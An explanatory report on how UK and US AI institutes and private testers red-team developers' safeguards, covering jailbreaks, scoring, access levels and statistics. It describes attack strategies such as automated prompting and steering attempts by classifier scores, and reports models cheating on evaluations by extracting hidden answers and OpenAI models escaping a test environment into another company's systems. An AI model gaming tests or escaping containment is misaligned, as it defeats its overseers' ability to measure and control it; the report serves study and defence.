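# Government safety institutes and contracted testers as checks on developers' AI safety claims

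## Developer safety claims and the outside bodies that test them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, equip them with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using the models to make weapons, break into computer networks or commit other serious crimes. With a new model, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it has. Most of the evidence in these reports comes from the developer's own tests. Since 2023, outside testers from government bodies, private firms and non-profits have attacked the same safeguards, with permission, to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, done before the model's general release.

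### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A deployed product rarely relies on a single safeguard. The company may first restrict who can open an account, or which accounts can use certain functions. A classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful ones, then screens the request. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it because of its refusal training, which trains it to decline such requests. Another classifier can read the answer and cut it off. Afterwards, the company can review flagged conversations and ban the account. Together, these measures make up the safeguard stack. A filter on the answer can keep dangerous information from leaving the system, while a ban comes after the user has read it and helps only if that user needed more.

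A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. In a 2026 article that The Indian Express carried, New York Times reporters described watching testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) look for one. Four experts in London asked a chatbot for help making anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own program to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them instructions.

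A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defines it more loosely, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, as "a general way of getting round a model's safety rules". Testers distinguish universal jailbreaks from ordinary ones because a serious misuse project needs answers to many questions. Someone with an ordinary jailbreak may have to start again for each question, while a universal one works for most of them and can be shared with people who could never have found it themselves.

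### What a developer claims when it says a safeguard works

A safeguard passes a very easy test when it blocks the attacks its developers used to build it. Everyone else cares about the claim that it also resists attacks they didn't use, from people who can see it working and change their approach.

Suppose a developer's staff write 1,000 harmful requests, using every disguise they can think of. They train a classifier on 800 and test it on the other 200, of which it blocks 198. The 99 percent figure is accurate, but it measures only how well the classifier handles disguises the staff thought of, because the same people wrote the training and test requests. An outsider may think of a disguise the staff missed, and nobody can tell from the 99 percent figure whether the classifier would block all of that person's requests or none.

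Attackers also try more than once. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting through, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeded would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Real attempts are not independent. A safeguard that stops one request will tend to stop near copies of it, which lowers the attacker's odds, while learning from each refusal raises them. This calculation is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows how a patient attacker can beat a safeguard that blocks a high share of single requests.

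A developer can overstate the safety of its model without acting in bad faith. It has to decide which attacks to try and when to stop looking, and a launch date gives it a reason to stop early. If its tests find no successful attacks, the safeguard may be strong or the search may have been too short.

People outside an AI company are badly placed to check its safety claims. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), published when the British government set up its institute, observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. Little had changed by January 2026, judging by *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It reports that public information rarely includes enough detail to establish the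 exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments or want more of them, so they have an interest in the remedy they propose. Still, readers can check how much of this detail a system card gives.

An outside tester tries attacks that the developer did not choose, and may know things that the developer's staff do not. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments could run evaluations on matters of national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. UK AISI has recruited from the intelligence agencies as well as from universities and technology companies. Outside testers also have less to gain from a good result. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime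 minister who created the institute, said in the New York Times article. A civil servant loses no sales when a safeguard fails. A private tester paid by the developer is less independent than a civil servant but more independent than the developer's own staff.

One universal jailbreak is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard resists new attacks, but a failed attempt to find one supports the claim only to the extent that the testers had skill, time and access to the system.

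### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at which, by Sunak's account, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, building on the work of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" and narrowed the remit, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. It would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team working alongside the Home Office. In July 2026 the government decided to move the institute to the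 Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The New York Times article reported that the AI Security Institute had roughly 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) in public funding. The institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and funding of £66 million per financial year. At that rate, £360 million would last more than five years, so it is not comparable to another body's annual budget. The institute may also receive part of another £500 million announced in the Budget. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street statement on remarks Prime Minister Andy Burnham made in late November 2026, that money is for the testing of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.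 The statement does not specify the institute's share.

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, looks for weaknesses in their safeguards and reports its findings to the developers, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times that the companies then try to fix the problems and report back. The institute can attack a whole product, using automated or hand-written attempts, or closely study one component of the stack. Its 2023 founding paper provided for both approaches.

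The same paper set limits that still shape the institute's work: it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. The government also conceded in advance that evaluations might not provide assurance that safeguards are effective. In his 2026 statement, Burnham kept the arrangement voluntary, asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation.

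### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart also dates from November 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under an executive order of President Biden, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. President Trump revoked Biden's orders on AI governance, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI below refers to the same body.

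CAISI's mandate is both to test AI systems and to promote American industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes CAISI the industry's main federal contact for testing. The centre is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly those involving cyber-attacks, biology and chemical weapons. It is also to assess rival countries' systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The statement does not list testing safeguards against misuse as a separate task, though CAISI has tested those too.

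CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The AP also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a wire story published by CNA in October 2026. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes.

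### Private testers

A contracted tester is a firm or non-profit that tests a model under an agreement with its developer, whether or not it is paid. Paid red-team firms can have specialists test an unreleased product for an agreed number of days, under a duty of confidentiality, and report in enough detail for the developer to fix the safeguards they broke. The developer is both the customer and the company whose safeguards are being tested, and it normally sets the scope of the test.

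Non-profit evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, have more freedom to choose their questions and to develop methods that other testers can adopt. They still need the developer's consent to see anything that is not public. Bounty and competition platforms invite many people to try to break a safeguard and pay those who succeed, which brings in a wider range of approaches than any single team could. An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong or the people able to break it may have chosen to spend their time on other work.

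Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, to go much further and check the whole company as well as its models. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they judge to be the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The next level involves more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Private testers today thus work largely from what the developer shows them, usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

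None of these bodies, public or private, approves or bans models. A developer can act on their findings, ignore them, or decline testing. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI.

### Tests of capability, safeguards and conduct

Outside testers also do a good deal of capability testing, which measures what a model can do, for instance whether it can carry out a cyber-attack or guide a beginner through laboratory work. Safeguard tests measure whether a misuser can get at that ability in the product as sold. UK AISI separates the two in its list of research questions, asking under cyber misuse how much AI systems can assist with attacks, and under safeguards how effective current protections are at preventing misuse. CAISI's recent draft guidance, which it opened to public comment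 through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns capability, since uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

The danger of misuse depends on both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Jailbreaking a model that can't provide useful information about pathogens does little harm, however easy it is. The same weakness in a safeguard becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

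Capability tests and safeguard tests can also interfere with each other. A model that refuses a dangerous task looks unable to do it, so a capability test run on the finished product may underestimate the model's abilities. Testers therefore like to have a helpful-only model, a version with its refusal training removed or never added, which shows what a successful attacker would gain. This version is less useful for judging the safeguards because it lacks one of the main ones.

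A model may also do harm that no user asked for. Developers now deploy models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent may deceive the people in charge of it or go beyond what they permitted. Tests of conduct check for such behaviour. The British government put it on UK AISI's agenda from the start, under the heading of loss of control. The institute also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. The discussion below covers tests of safeguards and tests of conduct, and includes capability results where they show how much a failure would matter.

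## How testers measure whether a safeguard holds

A safeguard test usually produces a number, such as a success rate or a count of hours. That number depends on what the testers decided beforehand: which requests to try, which version of the product to attack, how long to search and what to count as a success. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), addressed mainly to developers, proposes a five-step procedure for making these decisions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such a test in much more detail for an imagined developer. Three of the paper's six authors work at UK AISI. The paper describes a plan, and nobody has reported carrying out all of it.

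### The threat and the harmful requests

In UK AISI's procedure, the developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. It can turn a line from its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyber-attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. It should also say which attackers it has in mind, because a safeguard that stops a lone beginner may not stop an intelligence agency. Clymer and colleagues chose an attacker with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, who works on the project for more than two weeks.

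Specialists in the threat then write a set of harmful requests. They can't list everything a weapons project might need, so they sample requests from each stage of the work, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If a request is too dangerous to show even to testers, the specialists can substitute a safer one, but the developer then has to show that its safeguards treat the substitute as strictly as the original. The people who build the safeguards must not see the requests, or they may tune a classifier to that set.

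### What is under test

Testers can attack the model alone, the model with its classifiers, or the full product with its identity checks and account bans. They need to say which they attacked, because a result for one does not apply to the others.

Testing the full product is the most realistic option, but a tester who keeps losing accounts spends time opening new ones instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure these two tasks separately. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban anyone, but tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025), which introduced the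 paper, gives the same reason for testing components separately, which is that testing them all at once is often impractical.

The combined figure can still be wrong if the components affect each other. A classifier might force attackers to write long, strange prompts that a human reviewer would spot at once. The figure would then understate how well the two safeguards work together, though it would overstate this if one disguise got past both.

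### The search for an attack

UK AISI's procedure allows for several kinds of evidence about a safeguard. The easiest to collect comes from a fixed set of prompts, which testers can run on every new model. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, has just over 1,000 prompts written by experts to get past safeguards. A fixed set makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't adapt when an attack fails, as red-teamers and some automated attack programs do.

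Clymer and colleagues let their red team reword a request, break it into parts, start with whichever requests look easiest and assemble an answer from many conversations. The testers can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would. These advantages make their task easier than a novice attacker's, so any error is likely to exaggerate the danger.

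Testers also need a reason to keep trying. An employee who owns shares in the developer may not want to delay a launch, and any tester may get bored after a week of refusals. In the imagined test, contractors hold no shares and earn a flat wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. It also runs a public bounty that pays participants only for requests they get the model to fulfil.

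### Scoring the answers

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer, so testers have to judge how much the answer helps. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model (the version without safeguards) gives. If the helpful-only model gave eight correct steps and the jailbroken product gave four of them, the score would be about 0.5.

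This comparison measures how much help the safeguards withhold, but not whether that help is accurate. If the unguarded model gets a laboratory procedure wrong, a jailbreak that produces the same mistake can get a full score. Testers need a separate capability test to find out whether a jailbreak with a full score gives dangerous help.

The scoring rules also affect how hard the test is. In the hypothetical test, the red team learns its score after each submission and can try again, while a real novice might need weeks of failed work to find out that an answer was wrong. Clymer and colleagues considered penalising wrong submissions to imitate this, but the penalty would work only if testers didn't already know the answers, and people who test the same requests repeatedly learn them.

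A safeguard could also pass by blocking everything, so Scale AI pairs each harmful prompt in its Fortress benchmark with a harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless version. Several AI models score the answers against a checklist written for each prompt.

### Success rates

The most common measure is the share of attacks that succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In a report dated 18 November 2026, that chance for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7 percent for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological weapons.

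The same average can describe very different safeguards. At 5.7 percent, every request might succeed about once in 18 attempts, or about one request in 18 might succeed every time while the rest always fail. An attacker who kept retrying would eventually get every request through in the first case, but only about one in 18 in the second. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which a one-attempt rate does not measure.

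The rate also depends on the attacks in the set, and it makes a safeguard look stronger than it is if the developer trained its classifiers on the same attacks. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, compares each system's safety score under attack with its ordinary safety score and calls the difference the resilience gap. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. The gap shows how much an attack weakens a system, but a system that is already unsafe can have a small gap because its score has less room to fall.

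### Hours, dollars and moderation flags

Testers can account for patient attackers more directly by measuring effort, such as the number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues plot the number of requests each tester gets fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. The curve climbs slowly if the tester needs a new trick for every request, but stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply if the tester finds a universal jailbreak.

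How long a safeguard is measured to last depends on what counts as a universal attack. Clymer and colleagues require a method that is trivial to apply and gets the same answers as unrestricted access. The security research non-profit FAR.AI uses a less strict definition in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), where an attack is universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The same safeguard could last longer under the stricter definition.

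The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on who is attacking it. An expert may break a new model's safeguards in an afternoon with tools that took a year to develop on older models, but the result counts only the afternoon. A novice without those tools might never succeed, or may need only a few minutes if the expert's method appears on a public forum. Testers can therefore infer little about novices from expert hours unless they also consider how likely the method is to spread.

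FAR.AI expresses the search as a monetary cost, which can be compared with an attacker's budget. Readers need to know what that cost includes, because computing charges alone can make an attack look very cheap even if skilled people spent months designing it. Those charges also fall as AI services become cheaper.

Testers can also count the moderation flags they trigger, which are records that a classifier or monitoring system marked a conversation as suspicious. In a hypothetical example, a tester exempt from bans finds a universal jailbreak after 600 flags, and the developer normally bans an account after 20. A real attacker would have lost about 30 accounts. If each took two hours to replace, that would add 60 hours to the search. An attack that looks easy in a test without bans could therefore be laborious in practice.

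The count also has weaknesses. Flags slow an attacker only if the developer acts on them, and an attacker can spread the work over many accounts or practise on a different company's model. The finished jailbreak may raise no flags, in which case other people can use it without being flagged as its inventor was.

### From effort to harm

None of these measures shows how much harm a safeguard prevents. UK AISI argued in its May 2025 post that developers need thresholds linking a test result to a level of risk, so that the result can affect a decision about release. Clymer and colleagues propose making this link with a calculation they call an uplift model.

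They start with the chance that a novice succeeds after a given amount of work. Let Q be the number of harmful requests that the novice can make good use of in a day with an unguarded model. Then r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, the time needed to evade them for those r requests. The novice ends up with the same answers, and so with the same chance of success, but later:

P_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unguarded(r/Q)

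Suppose, with invented figures, that a project needs 60 answers and that the novice can use three a day. Getting through them takes 20 days with an unguarded model, or 50 if evading the safeguards adds 30 days. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 50, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 60 answers by four fifths. The developer then multiplies the average chance of success by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success, and subtracts the harm it would expect if the AI system did not exist.

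In this calculation, how much ten hours of evasion matters depends on how much time the model saves. Someone who saves six months by using the model will put up with ten hours of jailbreaking, while someone who saves an afternoon won't. But the inputs are mostly expert guesses, including how many people will try and how long they will persist. The calculation also assumes that safeguards deter attackers only by taking up their time, which leaves out fear of arrest. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that developers can choose them to err on the side of caution. They designed it for projects that take days or weeks, and it fits poorly where a few requests can cause serious harm, because the developer may have no time to respond.

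### Reporting, fixing and testing again

When an attack succeeds, the testers report it and the developer tries to fix the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report it. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks and would benefit from such a reporting channel.

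A fix may block only the exact attack that was reported, so testers have to change the attack and try again. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of a jailbreak and giving each to a different tester. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants CAISI and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, to do similar testing on a national scale by reproducing each reported jailbreak and its variants and trying them on other companies' models.

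Even a good fix is temporary, because many more people attack a model after its release and new methods appear. UK AISI asks developers to plan regular reassessments in advance. The hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming the model throughout its life and allows one month to fix a dangerous weakness. In one simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was enough time for a fix, though it would be too long for an attack that works in days.

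Developers must also decide which jailbreaks to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework to help developers agree on how severe a jailbreak is. It covers only attacks on cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

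| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | The jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works in at least two unrelated categories of cyber-attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
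| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The Forum adds severity and likelihood to get a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

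The framework resembles a draft scale Anthropic published in July 2026, which also has four axes and compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrated this comparison with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

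Rating a jailbreak against a moving baseline of what attackers can already do focuses attention on new abilities, but it also makes one company's rating depend on its competitors. If a rival's poorly guarded model will perform the same attack, the jailbreak adds little and scores low, even though the safeguard failed just as badly. The rating is therefore useful for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it is a poor measure of how well the safeguard was built.

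### What a failed search shows

Testers sometimes search for a long time without finding a way past a safeguard. How reassuring this is depends on how long they searched and how many people will attack the product after release.

As an illustration, assume testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If λ were high, a long search without a find would be very unlikely. The 95 percent upper bound on λ is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is ln(20)/T, or about 3/T.

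After 1,000 hours without a find, the 95 percent upper bound is 3 finds per 1,000 hours, or about one per 333 hours. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but testers cannot rule out any rate below the bound at that confidence level.

If 100 attackers each spend 10 hours on the released product, they spend 1,000 hours in total. At the bound of one find in 333 hours, they could expect three finds, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. A single find may be enough for all of them if the finder shares it. Testers would need 30,000 hours without a find to lower the bound to the point where the same 100 attackers could expect only 0.1 finds.

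The assumptions behind the bound often fail, and they can fail in either direction:

- **Skill.** Most attackers are less skilled than professional red-teamers, so their hours count for less. A released product may also attract a few people who are better than anyone on the test team.
- **Learning.** If a jailbreak takes 40 hours of groundwork, 100 people who each give up after 10 hours will find nothing, while one person who persists may succeed. On the other hand, people tend to try their best ideas early, so 100 newcomers may bring more good ideas than ten testers who have spent 100 hours each.
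- **New methods.** A technique published after the test can raise the rate overnight. The 1,000 hours are evidence only about the methods that the testers knew and tried.

Changes to the product during a test also cause problems. If the developer updates its classifiers halfway through, the earlier hours of testing are evidence about a version it no longer sells.

The same caution applies to automated searches. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, assembled from publicly documented techniques, against each of four models. It found no universal jailbreak in two of them and concluded that finding one would cost more than $14,200. If that is the amount it spent, the constant-rate assumption supports a 95 percent lower bound of only about $4,700 per jailbreak found, a third of FAR.AI's figure. That bound applies only to this search, and a different method could cost less. FAR.AI presents its standard as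 a minimum and says that meeting it does not make a model secure.

### Robust stacks and the models inside them

A product can resist attack because its model recognises and refuses harmful requests, or because classifiers block them before they reach the model. Testing the product as a whole does not show which safeguard stopped an attack.

Suppose that 1 attack in 100 succeeds against a product. The classifiers might let through 2 of the 100, of which the model answers one. Or they might let through 50, of which the model still answers only one. The success rate is the same in both cases, but the model in the first has learned far less from its safety training. The test therefore gives no reason to think that the model would refuse harmful requests unlike those it saw in training.

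Comparisons between successive models have the same problem. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, a band of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. If Fable 5 resists more attacks than its predecessor, the wider margin, which also causes more refusals for honest users, could explain the whole improvement.

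An ordinary customer may not care which safeguard stopped an attack, but the difference matters where the classifiers are absent. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud, for example, although other classifiers may block some of it. The company also expects to stop blocking activities such as penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) once it can better limit access to trusted users. If it then relaxes the classifiers for those users, more will depend on the model's own training, as it would if someone stole the model and ran it without its filters.

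A jailbreak that works on the bare model may also fail against the full product because the product's classifiers block it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* therefore advises testing both the underlying model and the full system. Testers can run the same attacks with the classifiers on and off, and record which safeguard stopped each failed attack. They should also look for new attacks with the classifiers off, because attacks designed to fool a classifier may not work best on the model. For a closed product, they can do this only if the developer gives them a version without the classifiers.

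## What the developer gives the tester: access, settings and time

Outside testers depend on the developer for more than a copy of the model. The developer decides whether they can switch off a classifier, learn how it works, keep their accounts after sending hundreds of suspicious messages, or start testing months before a launch. Each decision affects what the testers are likely to find.

### From a public account to the model's internals

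Testers can evaluate some models without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which METR carried out in 2025 without company involvement. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and study the models. Testers of a closed product such as ChatGPT have only the access a customer has, unless the company agrees to more.

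A customer account is poorly suited to testing. Safeguards hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may keep the tester from making enough attempts for a reliable statistic. The tester also can't start until the product is on sale, when criminals can already exploit any weakness.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the arrangements that need the developer's help by how far the tester can see into the model:

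- **Black-box access.** The tester sends inputs and reads outputs. The model may be an unreleased or helpful-only version, and the developer may let the tester read its reasoning or turn its classifiers off.
- **Grey-box access.** The tester also sees some of what happens inside, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was, or how a classifier responded to a message. The tester may be able to train the model further on new data.
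- **White-box access.** The tester can inspect and change the model's internal workings, and can examine the classifiers separately from the model.

Charnock and colleagues treat information as a separate matter, since a tester can know a great deal about a filter's design without being able to look inside the model. But the labels are not standard. Brundage and colleagues class helpful-only models, source code, logs and training details as "outside-the-box" access. Readers of a report that testers had "black-box access" therefore can't tell whether the testers had a helpful-only model, which matters a lot for a safeguard test.

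OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company by default gives outside assessors models and information that are "intended to be public or production-ready". It provides more when an evaluation needs it, and has at times given assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during development), helpful-only models and some of its own test results. One experiment required computing power that few outsiders have, so OpenAI ran the tests itself and asked outside assessors to review the method and results. The assessors could criticise the work and get it changed, but they had to rely on OpenAI to carry it out.

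### What OpenAI and Anthropic granted in 2025

The fullest public accounts of deep access to safeguards are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025. Each describes the company's work with the British and American institutes, and the table below draws on both.

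| Kind of access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not yet in use | Non-public prototypes | Several early versions of its classifiers, then newer ones |
| Models without safeguards | Helpful-only models with certain guardrails removed | Unprotected and helpful-only models |
| Choice of which safeguards are on | Selected safeguards and account bans off, plus custom set-ups | Models at several levels of protection, up to the full set |
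| Signals from the safeguards | The written reasoning of its safety monitors | The scores its classifiers gave |
| Documents | Internal guidance on biological misuse and details of safeguard design | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports and detailed content policy |

OpenAI's list covers only UK AISI. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It was looking for security flaws that would let an intruder take over a user's session. OpenAI does not mention giving CAISI the items in the table.

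CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* includes training data among the things the companies shared, but neither company's own list mentions training data, model weights or the ability to retrain a model. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, most of what OpenAI granted is black-box access with a lot of inside information, while Anthropic's classifier scores count as grey-box. OpenAI calls these "some of the deepest public-private collaborations" on testing AI for security and misuse, but the access on the published lists falls well short of white-box.

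Both companies describe the work as voluntary. Anthropic refers to agreements with the two institutes, but neither company mentions any right for the institutes to keep what they were given. Each company could presumably have withdrawn any of it as freely as it had granted it. Brundage and colleagues cite the institutes' tests as examples of unusually deep access, but write that outside access in general still depends on the developer's discretion.

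Several of these items make the search for a jailbreak faster. A classifier usually gives each message a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and three versions of a forbidden request score 0.98, 0.90 and 0.62, a customer sees only three refusals, but a tester who can read the scores knows that the third version came closest to getting through and starts the next attempt from there.

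OpenAI's safety monitors write out their reasoning as they judge a conversation. A tester who reads it can see which part looked suspicious and why, whereas a score shows only how suspicious the whole message looked.

Anthropic gave the testers a range of models, so they could develop an attack on a model without protection and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. They could also use its documents to decide where to look, which Anthropic contrasts with "searching blindly for weaknesses". The documents included specific requests that the company prohibits and the criteria it uses to judge answers, so testers could tell whether an answer counted as a failure.

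### How access changes the result

Testers with shallow access are likely to miss weaknesses. There are far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so when testers see only outputs, their results depend heavily on the techniques they happen to use. Without a version with the classifiers off, they also can't tell whether the model itself would have refused.

Capability tests show how much hidden information can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. OpenAI had given METR the model's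 raw reasoning, which can help expose such behaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5, caught many cases of cheating. A tester who sees only whether the model completed a task, and not its reasoning, may credit it with work it did not do.

Deep access can also make a product look easier to break than it is. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning or the details of the design, and that OpenAI had disabled its system for banning accounts. It says these conditions let UK AISI find failures that would be much harder to find for criminals without such access or skill. Near the end of the work, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that it would probably have noticed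 and eventually banned someone who tried this on the public product.

OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, which applies to finding a jailbreak, not to other people using it later. Testers can check whether the finished attack depends on their inside information by trying it on the ordinary product, from an ordinary account, with all safeguards and bans on. If it still works, the weakness is real, though a criminal without the testers' advantages might take longer to find it.

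To judge how worried to be, a reader therefore needs to know what access the testers had as well as whether they found a jailbreak. Finding none is better evidence of a strong safeguard if the testers had classifier scores and design documents than if they had only a customer's account. A jailbreak is more alarming if they found it with only a customer's account, because a criminal could have done the same.

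### The company's influence over the conclusion

A developer can shape a result without interfering in the test by choosing what the testers see. It may let them inspect its biological safeguards but not those against fraud, or give them access to only the stronger of two products. Even if the testers report honestly on what they saw, the public may take the result as a verdict on the company's safeguards in general.

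The developer can also influence what counts as a failure. UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". If a policy permits some kind of help that a weapons expert would consider dangerous, a safeguard that allows it has not failed by the company's definition. When UK AISI later tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute's jailbreak worked on all of them, so the choice of requests did not make the safeguards look stronger than they were. If the jailbreak had failed, readers could reasonably have asked whether OpenAI had chosen requests that its safeguards handled well.

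Even a tester working at the developer's offices sees only what the developer makes available. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then worked at OpenAI's offices to find out how the models had behaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They did ask for a more complete set of transcripts than OpenAI first provided, but a tester can make such a request only after noticing that something is missing.

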